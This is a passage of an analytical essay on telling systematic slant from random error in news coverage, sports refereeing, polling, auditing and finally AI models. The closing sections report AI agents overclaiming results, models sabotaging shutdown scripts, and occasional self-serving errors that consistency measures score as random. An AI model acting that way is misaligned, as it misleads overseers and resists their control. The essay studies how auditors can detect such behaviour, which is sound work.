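Most people accepted both honest and dishonest explanations for news errors. Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to say a desire to mislead was a major reason (60% against 32%), but they were also more likely to blame carelessness (67% against 46%). People who distrust the news seem to suspect it of both incompetence and bad faith.

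Another survey from about the same time, Gallup/Knight Foundation's *American Views 2020* (2020), seems to show far more suspicion. Between November 2019 and February 2020, pollsters asked more than 20,000 US adults which of three possibilities worried them most when a news report seemed inaccurate. The most common answer, at 52%, was that the reporter was misrepresenting correct facts. Another 28% chose the reporter making the facts up, and only 18% chose honest errors. *American Views 2020* concludes that Americans see inaccurate news as intentional.

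But the question was about concern, not causes. A reader may believe that nine errors in ten are careless and still be most concerned about the deliberate one. The party figures support this reading. In Gallup's survey, 79% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans chose one of the two deliberate explanations, although Republicans were more likely to choose invented facts. If the question had measured beliefs about causes, the large party gap in Pew's survey should have appeared here too.

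Gallup also asked about news organisations that respondents personally distrust. Of all respondents, 74% said these organisations were trying to persuade people to adopt a certain viewpoint, while 16% said they were trying to report accurately and fairly but couldn't. People often distrust an outlet because they think it pushes a viewpoint, so their answers partly repeat their reason for distrusting it.

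A later Gallup and Knight survey combined several complaints in one question. Bauder (2023) reported for the Associated Press that half of Americans believed national news organisations intend to "mislead, misinform or persuade" the public, but a columnist can try to persuade readers without getting any facts wrong. The question was also worded as an awkward negative. According to The Week's *A 'striking' number of Americans believe news outlets intentionally mislead public*, the 50% had disagreed that news organisations do not intentionally mislead.

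A Pew Research Center survey from October 2020 comes closest to separating slant from honest error. It asked 10,059 adults about election coverage by the news sources they used most. Two-thirds had seen these sources present facts in a way that favoured one side, 56% said their sources had published breaking news before fully verifying it, and 37% said their sources had reported made-up news intended to mislead. Donald Trump's supporters were more likely than Joe Biden's to report one-sided facts (73% against 64%), and the gap was wider for made-up news (45% against 22%).

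Even these questions don't separate random error from slant as statisticians define them. A one-sided report can be accurate, and a hasty one can contain errors that suit the outlet. To separate the two, a pollster would have to ask which side each error helped and whether the errors helped one side more often, which none of these surveys did.

### Corrections and stories people know at first hand

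Readers who see a published correction learn the truth after the event, which chatbot users rarely do. In Pew's survey from early 2020, 51% said that seeing an official correction made them more confident in a news organisation, 12% said it made them less confident and 36% said it made no difference. People were describing their own reactions. To find out whether corrections restore trust, researchers would have to measure trust before and after readers saw one.

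Only 36% of respondents remembered seeing a correction in the previous few months, and 69% thought news organisations try to cover up their mistakes.

An outlet that corrects every mistake shows that it cares about accuracy, but its mistakes may still lean one way. If 60% of them favour party A, a reader needs to see about 194 mistakes to distinguish this from an even split, the same calculation as for version two of the fact-checking chatbot. At one correction a month, that takes 16 years. A researcher could collect 194 corrections from an archive in a day, but published corrections are not a random sample of errors. If A's supporters complain more often than B's, the outlet will correct more of the errors that hurt A, and an unslanted outlet will appear to lean towards B.

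Some readers can check a story against their own knowledge. Gottfried and colleagues found that 59% of adults had come across a news story about an event they had witnessed or a subject they considered themselves expert in. Of those who thought the story was at least somewhat well done, 74% expected news in general to be largely accurate, compared with 39% of those who thought it was poorly done. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for political party.

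Readers may be generalising from the one story they can check, or those who already distrust the news may judge that story more harshly. A single bad story is reasonable evidence that an outlet is careless but much weaker evidence that it is slanted, because even an unslanted outlet's political errors help one side or the other.

### Each side sees slant against itself

In 1985, Vallone, Ross and Lepper reported that partisans on both sides who watched the same news coverage found it slanted against their own side. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect. Feroz and Kunst (2026) write in *Can AI Debias the News?* that partisans' tendency to see neutral or balanced coverage as biased against them has held up across topics, media formats and countries.

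The same pattern appears in a Pew survey about made-up news during the 2020 US election, reported by The Washington Times (2020). In the survey, 69% of Republicans said the made-up news was mostly intended to hurt the Republican Party, and 63% of Democrats said it was mostly intended to hurt theirs. The two groups can't both be right, so at least 63% of one party's respondents were wrong.

These results count against the simple claim that people overlook slant because they attribute errors to chance, since partisans often see a slant in coverage that has none. But such false alarms can also protect a slanted outlet, because if readers accuse every outlet of slant, their accusations don't help anyone identify the outlets that really are slanted.

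The hostile media effect can arise without hostility. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model of news outlets, two reasonable readers with opposite beliefs would lower their opinion of the same balanced outlet because of different stories.

Gallup/Knight Foundation found that 64% of people were more concerned about bias in other people's news than in their own, while 34% were more concerned about their own. Among Republicans whose main source leaned right, 50% saw at least a fair amount of bias in it, compared with 74% of those whose main source was moderate or left-leaning. This could mean that people overlook slant in their favour, or that they pick sources they have found to be fair. Democrats showed no such difference, at 43% for those with a left-leaning main source and 39% for those with a moderate or conservative one.

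### Finding the biased words

To test whether people overlook slant in their favour, researchers need texts whose slant they already know. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (Hinterreiter, 2026) describes such a test with 214 Americans, which used biased wording instead of factual errors.

Participants first read nine short news statements about Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Six groups saw a visual aid with each statement, such as grey highlighting on biased words or a gauge of how biased the statement was, and a seventh saw none. All then read six statements about abortion without any aid and clicked on the words they considered biased. Three researchers had already marked the biased words, and the statements came equally from the left, centre and right.

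On average, participants found 32% of the words the researchers had marked as biased, and 76% of the words they clicked were among those marked. People who readily call a whole outlet biased may therefore often miss individual biased words. The three researchers agreed only moderately with one another (0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so some of the participants' misses may have been reasonable disagreements.

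Hinterreiter reports that participants had an average sensitivity (d′) of 1.08, a measure that adjusts for how readily they clicked. Hinterreiter concludes that both liberals and conservatives were worse at detecting biased words in statements that matched their own politics, and that this match was the strongest predictor of poor detection.

The drop was small, though. The reported coefficients imply that d′ was about 0.1 lower for matching statements among both liberals and conservatives. Among moderates, d′ was 0.18 higher for matching statements, and the significance tests compared the other two groups with moderates. Judging by the reported standard errors, neither the liberals' drop nor the conservatives' would be significant on its own. F1, a second measure of accuracy, fell by about 0.07 for liberals on matching statements, from an overall average of 0.47, but did not clearly change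 for conservatives. The evidence that people overlook slant in their favour is therefore stronger for liberals, who also made up more of the sample.

When asked how biased each statement was as a whole, even liberals rated their own side's statements about 0.3 points more biased than the others on a six-point scale. They seem to have sensed the bias without being able to say where it was. This counts against the idea that partisans simply excuse their own side, and it shows that asking people whether a text is biased measures something different from asking them to find the bias.

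Participants may also have mistaken emotion for bias. Their ratings of a statement's emotion and bias had a correlation of 0.71. Readers who rely on tone will miss a slant in calm prose, and may suspect one in a heated but balanced report.

Participants who had seen highlighted words later had a d′ about 0.25 higher than those who had seen no visual aid, so the examples seem to have taught them what to look for. Those who had seen the gauge found more of the biased words (38%, compared with 25%), but their d′ did not clearly improve, so the gauge may mainly have made them more willing to click.

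### Softening a headline

Feroz and Kunst varied the text rather than the readers. In their first study, 176 Republicans read ten opinion headlines with short descriptions from MSNBC, a left-leaning American news channel. Each appeared at random either in its original form or in a version that OpenAI's o3-mini had softened by replacing emotive words. For example, where a headline described an order by President Trump as an "attack" on the Civil Rights Act, o3-mini changed "attack" to "criticism".

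Participants rated the softened versions only 0.09 points less biased against conservatives, on a scale from 0 to 6. The 95% interval runs from a drop of 0.22 to a rise of 0.04, so the change may be due to chance. The softened versions also did no better on trustworthiness, completeness or readers' openness to the argument.

A separate group of 100 conservatives, who saw both versions side by side, did notice a difference, rating the softened versions 59.4 out of 100 for bias against conservatives and the originals 63.1. That gap equals about 0.22 points on the main study's scale, which is at the very edge of its interval, so the main study can't quite rule out an effect of that size. Still, as with paired prompts, a small difference in slant is easier to see when both versions are shown, and news readers normally see only one.

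In the second study, o3-mini could rephrase whole sentences. It changed the description of the order from "a license to discriminate" to "viewed as permitting discrimination", which turns the writer's accusation into a report of what other people think. Conservatives rated these versions 0.34 points less biased than the originals, with an interval from 0.20 to 0.48, and found them more trustworthy. Their perception of slant changed with the framing, so it was not just a reaction to the other side's views.

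Perceived slant can fall without actual slant falling. The model was told to match "a conservative communication style", so conservatives may have liked the new versions better because they had moved towards conservatives' views, whether or not they had moved closer to neutral. In a check of the headlines, other conservative raters thought that a factual claim had changed in 38% of their comparisons, compared with 24% for the softened versions. Liberals saw no more bias against their own side in the new versions than in the originals.

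Feroz and Kunst also had o3-mini answer as each participant. In the first study, these simulated readers rated the softened headlines 0.44 points less biased, nearly five times the drop among real readers. An editor who tested headlines only on simulated readers would have concluded that replacing a few words was enough.

### What perceived slant can measure

The two experiments suggest that perceived slant depends partly on the text and partly on the reader. Suppose a newspaper makes 200 errors about two parties, A and B, and readers notice three quarters of the errors that hurt their own side but only a quarter of those that help it. The table compares an unslanted newspaper with one whose errors favour A 60% of the time.

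| | Unslanted newspaper | Newspaper slanted towards A |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 100 favour A, 100 favour B | 120 favour A, 80 favour B |
| Noticed by A's supporters | 25 favour A, 75 favour B | 30 favour A, 60 favour B |
| Noticed by B's supporters | 75 favour A, 25 favour B | 90 favour A, 20 favour B |
| Both tallies added together | 100 favour A, 100 favour B | 120 favour A, 80 favour B |

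Supporters of each side conclude that both newspapers lean towards the other side. B's supporters are right about one newspaper, which does lean towards A. In this example, A's supporters get that newspaper's direction wrong whenever they are more than 1.5 times as likely to notice an error that hurts their side as one that helps it. The small drop in Hinterreiter's experiment suggests the real imbalance may be weaker than in the table, although that experiment tested biased wording, not errors.

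As the last row shows, if the two groups are the same size and equally partisan, their blind spots cancel out and the combined tally shows the true slant. So agreement between opponents is better evidence than a complaint from one side alone. This is why it mattered that both Democrats and Republicans saw a left lean in most companies' chatbots.

But the two groups may not be equally partisan. Gallup/Knight Foundation found that 68% of Republicans saw a great deal of political bias in news coverage, compared with 27% of Democrats. That gap could arise because most of the outlets people had in mind lean left, because Republicans are more suspicious of the news, or both. The survey results don't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows which reports respondents had in mind or whether those reports were slanted.

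A survey can show which explanations for errors people find plausible and how these differ between groups. To measure how many slanted reports people catch and how many fair ones they wrongly call slanted, the pollster has to choose the reports. She could show respondents a set of real reports, some accurate and some containing errors that the outlet later corrected, and ask them to find each error, name the side it helped and say whether it was deliberate. Readers who found the errors but called nearly all of them careless would be excusing the slant by judging each error on its own. The hostile media effect would appear if readers called errors deliberate only when the errors hurt their own side.

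## How slant was found in refereeing, polling and accounting

Sports fans often accuse referees of bias, just as news readers accuse journalists. But leagues keep records of every game, so a researcher can check the fans' accusation against hundreds of thousands of decisions. Election results can be used to check pollsters in a similar way, and auditors examine companies' estimates. Everyone in these fields expects errors, and researchers found a slant only by testing whether the errors leaned in one direction.

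### Race and foul calls in basketball

Price and Wolfers (2010), in *Racial Discrimination Among NBA Referees*, reported that players in the NBA, North America's main professional basketball league, were called for more fouls when the referees were of the opposite race. According to ESPN's *Even NBA study might confirm racial bias in officiating*, they studied more than 600,000 foul calls made between 1991 and 2004.

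Price and Wolfers looked at whether the gap in fouls between white and black players changed with the racial make-up of the three-person refereeing crew. A simple count of fouls by race would have been misleading, because black and white players tend to play different positions and some referees call more fouls than others. Pope, Price and Wolfers repeated the analysis for later seasons in *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (2014). The table gives that paper's figures for average fouls per 48 minutes, the length of a game.

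| White referees in crew | White players, 2003–06 | Black players, 2003–06 | Gap, 2003–06 | Gap, 2007–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.13 | 4.40 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 4.92 | 4.35 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 4.78 | 4.31 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 4.67 | 4.23 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

In the 2003–06 seasons, the gap narrowed as the number of white referees rose. Playing style can't easily explain this, because the league doesn't match crews to teams by race. *In-Group Favoritism and Peer Effects in Wrongful Acquittals* (Mocan and Osborne-Christenson, 2022) tested for such matching in 2015–2019 and found no link between a crew's racial make-up and the minutes black players spent on court.

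For the original seasons, 1991–2002, Pope and colleagues estimated that a player received 0.182 more fouls per 48 minutes from a crew entirely of the other race than from one entirely of his own, after adjusting for differences between individual players and referees. This slant was about 4% of the average foul rate.

No single game could reveal such a slant. A player who is on court for 36 minutes would receive one extra foul about every seven games. Even if one team fielded only black players and the other only white ones, replacing an all-black refereeing crew with an all-white one would shift the difference between the teams' foul counts by only about 0.9. Each team receives about 22 fouls, and if these came at random, the difference would typically vary by six or seven from game to game.

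Even 12 seasons of data were only just enough to detect the slant. The data contained 259,014 records, one for each player in each game, and the standard error was 0.062 fouls. Multiplying that error by 2.8 gives a minimum detectable effect of 0.17 fouls, barely below the slant the researchers found.

### How the league missed it

The league commissioned its own study from the Segal Company, a consulting firm. Price and Wolfers knew only which three referees had worked each game, while the consultants knew which referee had made each of about 148,000 calls. The consultants concluded that there was "no material relationship between race and calling".

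One of their main arguments rested on R-squared, the share of the variation in fouls that a statistical model explains. Their model explained 14% without information about race, and adding race made no measurable difference. But even a real slant would hardly change R-squared if it were small. If two equally large groups of records differ by 0.182 fouls on average and the standard deviation is 3.34, group membership explains (0.091/3.34)², or 0.07%, of the variation, which would leave an R-squared of 0.14 at 0.14 after rounding.

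The consultants also dismissed Price and Wolfers' estimates as slim compared with that standard deviation, "even if the coefficient is statistically significant". The standard deviation explains why spectators couldn't see the slant in one game, but the slant still matters because extra fouls add up over a season while random variation averages out. ESPN reports Wolfers' estimate that 1.8% of games, or about three per team every two seasons, would have ended differently if the crews had matched the racial mix of the players.

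*Understanding the NBA Analysis* (Wolfers, 2007) reported that two of the three relevant models in the league's analysis showed a statistically significant bias towards players of the referee's own race. The third took no account of differences in playing style. A later reanalysis, *Biased Referees?* (Price and Wolfers, 2012), showed that the league's data confirmed the original result, according to the economist David Berri in Time. The league continued to reject the study.

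The consultants had also checked whether calls were correct, and found no material difference in accuracy across combinations of the referee's and player's race. This is a more direct test than counting fouls, but their summary doesn't give the error rates or how small a difference the test could have detected.

### What happened after the publicity

The New York Times put the study on its front page in May 2007. Pope and colleagues estimated the slant at 0.230 fouls in the four seasons before the coverage and almost exactly zero in the four seasons after. League officials told them that the league had not discussed the study with referees or changed their training or incentives, so Pope and colleagues think that referees corrected themselves once they knew about the slant.

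The evidence that the slant vanished is weaker than the evidence that it existed. The 95% interval for the later seasons runs from about −0.17 to +0.17, so a slant nearly as large as the original could have remained. The fall from 0.230 to zero is statistically significant only at the 10% level.

Mocan and Osborne-Christenson had a better way to check referees' decisions, because the league now reviews video of the last two minutes of close games and publishes whether each decision was right. They had assistants identify the referee responsible for each decision, which gave them 15,978 decisions from 1,482 games. Overall, 8.5% of decisions not to call a foul were wrong. Referees were no harsher on players of the other race when calling fouls, but they were 2.2 percentage points more likely to miss a foul by a player of their own race.

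The result fits the referees' incentives, because wrongly calling fouls reduced their chance of working in the playoffs, while missing them did not. But the evidence for both parts of the result is limited. The data contain only about 160 wrongly called fouls. By the formulas given earlier, the test could reliably detect a racial difference in these errors only if it was about 6 percentage points or more, which is larger than the error rate itself. By a similar rough calculation, the test of missed fouls had less than an even chance of detecting a real difference of 2.2 percentage points. When a test this weak finds an effect, its estimate tends to be too large.

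### Umpires with and without electronic monitoring

In baseball, when the batter doesn't swing, the umpire behind home plate calls the pitch a "strike", which helps the pitcher, or a "ball", which helps the batter. In *Strike Three*, Parsons, Sulaeman and colleagues (2011) found that umpires called fewer strikes for pitchers whose race or ethnicity differed from their own.

A slant like this is also too small to see in one game. Suppose a third of the pitches an umpire judges are strikes, and a pitcher of his own race gets one percentage point more. Over 150 judged pitches in a game, this adds at most 1.5 strikes. By the two-group formula, a researcher would need about 35,000 pitches by pitchers of the umpire's own race, and as many by others, to detect the slant.

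Some ballparks had a computerised system that checked umpires' calls. In the abstract of an earlier version, Parsons and colleagues reported that the effect existed only where umpires faced little scrutiny, such as in parks without the system, at poorly attended games and on pitches that couldn't end the batter's turn. In the published abstract, they softened "only" to "mainly".

Pitchers also seem to have adapted when they expected bias, by throwing more pitches that left the umpire little room for judgement, such as fastballs over the plate. These are easier to hit, so some of the harm came through batters' hits rather than the umpire's calls. An auditor who examined only the calls would underestimate how much the slant harmed those pitchers.

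Other researchers have questioned the finding. Birnbaum (2010) examined an early version of the study closely in *Is There Racial Bias Among Umpires?* and was not convinced. Baseball Prospectus' *Caught Looking* describes two later studies of millions of pitches, one covering 1997–2008 and the other 1989–2010, while Parsons and colleagues covered 2004–2008. The working paper *Racial Discrimination Among MLB Umpires* discusses how results can change with the period, the statistical model and how researchers classify players' race. Because the slant is so small, these choices can determine whether a study finds it. The evidence from baseball is therefore less secure than that from basketball, where the slant reappeared at a similar size in new seasons.

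If the monitoring result is right, the rule that an accidental slant stays the same under scrutiny may not hold for people. An umpire who never meant to favour anyone may still take more care when he knows someone is checking.

### Polls that are wrong together

Poll readers get a published figure for random error, which basketball fans and chatbot users lack. *Survey Statistics* (2026) gives the example of a poll of 609 people about the 2012 presidential election in Tennessee. If voters are evenly split, the margin of error for a poll of that size is 1.96 × √(0.25/609), or about 4 percentage points. This covers the chance involved in who was sampled, but not a poor guess about who will vote or a tendency for one candidate's supporters to ignore pollsters' calls.

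In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (2018), Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 state-level American elections between 1998 and 2014. The polls' typical error was about 3.5 points, roughly twice what their stated margins implied.

Polls of the same election tended to be wrong in the same direction. This shared error averaged about 2 percentage points, regardless of direction. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest that it arises because pollsters have trouble reaching the same groups of people and use similar rules to decide who is likely to vote. Individual polls also varied more than simple random sampling would predict.

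These figures imply that about half of the mean squared error was shared, if the shared errors follow a bell curve. The table compares the margin of error based on sampling error alone with one that includes the other errors.

| Polls averaged | Margin from sampling error alone | Margin including other errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±3.4 points | ±6.9 points |
| 10 | ±1.1 points | ±5.1 points |
| 100 | ±0.3 points | ±4.9 points |

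The stated margin of error is therefore most misleading when there are many polls. Suppose ten polls give candidate A an average of 52% of the two-party vote. Once the error shared by the polls is included, A has a more than one in five chance of losing. A reader who relies on the stated margins will think A is almost certainly ahead and take the agreement between the polls as confirmation.

A precise figure for random error can thus make readers overlook a slant, because it looks like a figure for the whole error.

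Comparing polls with one another doesn't reveal the error they share. Selb, Chen and colleagues, in *Bias and Variance in Multiparty Election Polls*, write that systematic errors are hard to assess "against the background noise of sampling variance". Comparing polls with the election result solves most of this problem, although polls measure opinion before election day. Tierney and Volfovsky (2022), in *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling*, warn that typical estimates of polling error are extremely sensitive to the time between the poll and the election.

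An error that polls share in one election also needn't favour the same party in the next. To test whether polls generally favour one party, a researcher has to compare many elections, and extra polls of the same election help much less. When polls of the same election share half of their squared error, 4,221 polls in 608 elections give about as much information as 1,050 independent polls. They give even less if elections in the same year share errors.

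### Estimates that are each reasonable

Company accounts contain many estimates, such as how many customers won't pay their bills or how long a machine will last. An auditor can rarely show that one of these figures is wrong, because a range of values is reasonable. A manager who wants to report a higher profit can choose the favourable end of every range.

AS 2810 is an auditing standard issued by the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American public companies. It requires auditors to consider whether management is biased when its estimates are each reasonable but differ from the auditor's best estimates in a way that raises profit overall. ISA 540 (Revised), the international standard on estimates, likewise requires auditors to consider whether judgements that are reasonable individually may together indicate bias. According to the standard, auditors may be able to see such bias only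 across groups of estimates or over several years.

Suppose a company makes a profit of $100 million, and six of its estimates each raise that profit by $2 million compared with the auditor's best estimate. If any difference within $3 million is reasonable, all six pass, but together they raise profit by $12 million. Six honest, independent estimates would all lean the same way only 3.1% of the time, as often as six coin tosses all match. In practice, estimates are less independent, because a manager who is sincerely optimistic about the economy will expect both fewer unpaid bills and fewer unsold goods.

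The direction of a slant can also change from year to year. AS 2810 tells auditors to watch for estimates that cluster at one end of their ranges in one year and at the other end in the next, because a company may be moving profit from good years to bad ones. An auditor who averaged the two years would find no slant, so she has to compare the direction of each year's estimates with what management wanted that year.

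Outsiders who see only the published accounts have a harder task. Many of their tests use accruals, the part of profit that has not yet arrived as cash. The tests predict a company's normal accruals from figures such as its sales and equipment, and treat the remainder as possible manipulation. In 1995, Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney found that several of these tests were unlikely to detect manipulation of a plausible size, such as 1% to 5% of a company's assets. The tests also raised too many false alarms about companies with unusually good or bad results.

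In 1999, Beneish used a wider set of warning signs, and his model identified about half of the manipulators in his data before the public found out. That may still not be accurate enough to judge individual companies. If 20 companies in 1,000 manipulate their profits, a test that catches half of them but also flags 10% of the honest ones will flag ten manipulators and 98 honest companies.

A tiny profit is unremarkable in any one company, but pooling many companies' results can reveal a pattern. In 1997, Burgstahler and Dichev found surprisingly few companies with small losses and surprisingly many with small profits. They estimated that 30–44% of companies that would have had a small loss had managed their accounts to report a profit. But Durtschi and Easton argued in 2005 that the pattern could come partly from how researchers chose companies and scaled their profits, so even a large pool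 can mislead if the comparison is flawed.

### How far the comparison with chatbots goes

The successful tests began with a rule for deciding which side a decision helped, so nobody had to judge whether a particular call looked suspicious. A foul counts against the player who receives it, a poll can overstate only one of two candidates' shares, and a low estimate of unpaid bills raises profit. The researchers then pooled many decisions and made a fair comparison. In basketball, the comparison was fair because crews were assigned without regard to race. Polls were compared with the votes, and accounting estimates with the auditor's own best estimates.

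Auditing a chatbot is in some ways easier than studying referees. Price and Wolfers depended on the league to send different crews to similar games, but an auditor can use paired prompts. She can also collect as many answers within days as a basketball league produces records in 12 seasons. That speed matters because a developer may replace the model within months.

But she may not know which two sides to compare, whereas race was an obvious category to test in American sport and profit is an obvious motive in accounting. She also can't check many of a chatbot's answers against a known result, as pollsters can after an election, and outsiders can't pool private conversations as they can pool the records of basketball games.

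A chatbot's errors are also less varied than those of a league's referees. The NBA draws its crews from a pool of 60 to 70 people, whose individual slants may partly cancel out. Millions of people using the same model all get the same slant. Asking it again in another conversation is more like repeating a poll with the same faulty method than getting a second referee.

None of these studies measured whether fans, poll readers or investors noticed the slant, so they can't show that random errors hid it from them. They do show that experts can dismiss a real slant because the variation around it is so large, as the basketball league's consultants did.

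## Telling a misaligned model from an error-prone one

When an AI agent deletes the wrong files or reports a test it never ran, its developers have to decide whether it is misaligned or made a mistake. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, call a system misaligned if it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and mistaken if it doesn't know that its output will be harmful. Their example of a mistake is an AI that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it didn't know the line needed maintenance. They use "know" broadly, so a bias that a model has learned as a kind of instinct also counts as misalignment.

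The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Shah and colleagues recommend several remedies for mistakes, including making the AI more capable. But making a misaligned model more capable may only make it better at doing what its developers didn't want.

### Splitting errors over repeated runs

One way to tell a misaligned model from an error-prone one is to ask the model the same question many times. Hägele and colleagues reasoned that a model with a wrong goal would keep failing in the same way, while an error-prone one would fail differently from run to run. They measured this with error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias.

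The researchers collected about 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models. All of these models have newer successors. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, programming problems marked by automatic tests, and safety questions, such as whether the model would accept changes to its training objectives. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function.

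In all these settings, errors became more inconsistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take more reasoning, which could explain the pattern, so Hägele and colleagues also compared different answers to the same question. Answers with longer reasoning had higher error-incoherence, although they were about as accurate as those with shorter reasoning. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was less clear.

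Hägele and colleagues infer that future AIs will sometimes cause industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. In a summary of their paper, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the plant melt down. They make an exception for goals that developers train into a model by mistake, because the bias from a badly specified goal remains even as the model improves and its other errors shrink.

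Tech Policy Press' *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* takes the paper's observations seriously but argues that they don't justify its conclusion that governance should focus on preventing accidents. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique from February 2026, objects that bias can come from a lack of ability. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question every time probably doesn't know the chemistry, but the measure counts its error as bias, as it would a consistent lie.

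### Errors that all go one way but count as random

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a model can be misaligned only some of the time. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 70% of runs and gives the same self-serving wrong answer in the other 30%. Every error is in the same direction, yet by this measure the errors are entirely random.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) traced this problem to the way the measure averages answers. In the multiple-choice tests behind the findings on model size, the measure gives the letter the model chose in each run a probability of nearly 1, and each other letter a probability of about one in a trillion. It then averages the logarithms of these probabilities, and the logarithm of one in a trillion is −27.6. The correct answer is missing from 30% of runs, so its average logarithm is 0.3 ×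 −27.6, or −8.3. The self-serving answer is missing from 70%, so its average is −19.3. Converting these averages back into probabilities makes the correct answer about 60,000 times as likely as the self-serving one. The model's average answer is therefore almost perfectly correct, so its bias is almost zero and nearly all its error counts as variance.

The same thing happens whenever the most common answer is clearly the correct one. Hägele and colleagues also ran their analysis with squared errors and found similar trends. The table shows the results of both versions for four invented models.

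| Correct | Self-serving error | Other error | Error-incoherence, logarithms | Error-incoherence, squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 15% | 15% | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 30% | 70% | 0% | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The version with logarithms gives the same score to a model whose errors are all self-serving and to one whose errors split evenly. The version with squared errors separates them only slightly. If a model's only error is the self-serving one, its squared-error score equals its share of correct answers. Misbehaviour therefore looks more random as it gets rarer, and a model that misbehaves in 1% of runs scores 0.99.

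An auditor who recorded the direction of each error would do better. In 30 runs, the first model in the table has a 92% chance of making at least six errors, which is enough for a significant result on the sign test if they all go the same way. But even when a model has no aim, its errors on a single question are often the same tempting wrong answer, so the auditor needs many questions, including some on which the self-serving answer is not the tempting one.

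Graham and colleagues argue that the flaw alone could produce the reported effect of model size. If a weak model always gets a question wrong, that question adds to the model's error but not to its variance, which lowers its score. A stronger model that always gets the question right doesn't have that error, so its score can be higher even if it changes its answers less often than the weak model.

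A reanalysis of the original data used four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four measures fell from the smallest to the largest model in each of three model families, so by these measures larger models were more consistent.

The finding about reasoning length is harder to explain away. Models are less accurate on questions that take longer reasoning, and lower accuracy tends to lower the flawed measure, but the measure rose on those questions. The 60,000-to-1 calculation also doesn't apply to the programming tests, which used squared errors, or to most of the frontier-model tests, in which the models gave a probability for each option instead of a single letter. But even if longer reasoning makes errors less consistent, the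 70/30 case shows that inconsistent errors can still be self-serving.

### A fixed slant in a growing amount of noise

A slant can also become a smaller share of the error without doing less harm. Suppose an AI agent places orders for a company and overpays a favoured supplier by an average of $10 an order, with random variation around that average. The table uses squared errors and the sample-size formula for 80% power.

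| Standard deviation of random error | Error-incoherence | Supplier's average gain over 10,000 orders | Orders needed to detect the slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 80% | $100,000 | 31 |
| $50 | 96% | $100,000 | 196 |
| $100 | 99% | $100,000 | 785 |

Even in the last row, the random errors in 10,000 orders typically add up to only about $10,000 in either direction. The company loses roughly the same amount in all three cases, but the agent in the last row looks the most like a harmless, error-prone one.

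The February critique gave a similar example, a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million, and challenged the idea that its high incoherence is reassuring. Sohl-Dickstein, the senior author of the Hot Mess paper, replied that this would be a much better situation because the bad behaviour would be less consistent over time and across copies of the model.

Random errors can ruin a plan in which every step must succeed. If a model carries out each of 20 steps correctly 90% of the time, the whole plan works only 12% of the time. But random errors may not protect people against a small slant repeated thousands of times, such as a pattern of overpayments, because each overpayment can happen even if others fail.

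Sohl-Dickstein also wrote that a deceptive schemer "maps cleanly onto bias-dominated failures", because it will consistently bring about an outcome people don't want. That holds for a model that deceives every time, but not in the 70/30 case or for a model that lies only occasionally, like the opportunist adviser in the economists' models.

He and his co-authors revised their summary after the critique, and one of them conceded that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. They do not appear to have replied to the re-measurement that Graham and colleagues published months later, in October 2026.

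### When the auditor doesn't know whom the errors favour

An auditor who suspects a party slant knows the two sides in advance. A misaligned model might favour its own continued operation, its developer, other copies of itself, a high test score or whatever pleases the user, and the auditor may not think to test for the right one. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. Their method requires a well-defined correct outcome, so it can measure little about open-ended goals or hidden objectives.

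She could test many candidates, but each test adds a chance of a false alarm. If she runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level on a model with no slant, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. With 100 tests, it is over 99%. To avoid this, she can divide the 5% among the tests, as before. The table shows how many answers she then needs to find a slant like the one in version two of the fact-checking chatbot.

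| Directions tested | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 970 |
| 20 | 1,850 |
| 100 | 2,320 |
| 1,000 | 2,970 |

Testing for a slant in a thousand directions takes only about three times as many answers as testing for one, so an auditor who can easily generate answers can manage the problem of false alarms. Judging every error against a thousand possible beneficiaries takes more work, and none of this helps if the true beneficiary isn't on her list. Many tasks also give a model no chance to act on its aim. If only one task in a hundred affects whether the model keeps running, she needs a hundred times as many tasks to test whether it aims to keep itself running.

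An auditor may find that a model's errors clearly lean one way and still not know why. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports that AI agents overclaimed in 78.1% of 800 research runs. Overclaiming could raise the agent's score, please the user or both, but it could also be a habit learned from how people write up research. To measure the slant, an auditor would also have to count the runs in which agents understated their results.

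Even an error that plainly favours the model can have an innocent cause. Graham and colleagues describe an experiment in which reasoning models worked through a series of problems under instructions to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script instead, which looked like self-preservation. Other researchers later found that the sabotage largely stopped once the prompt made clear that shutting down took priority over finishing the task.

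### Sorting scheming from malfunction in real incidents

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually can't rerun the task with a clearer prompt. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for real cases of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They searched posts on X from October 2025 to March 2026 for screenshots of AI conversations and links to them.

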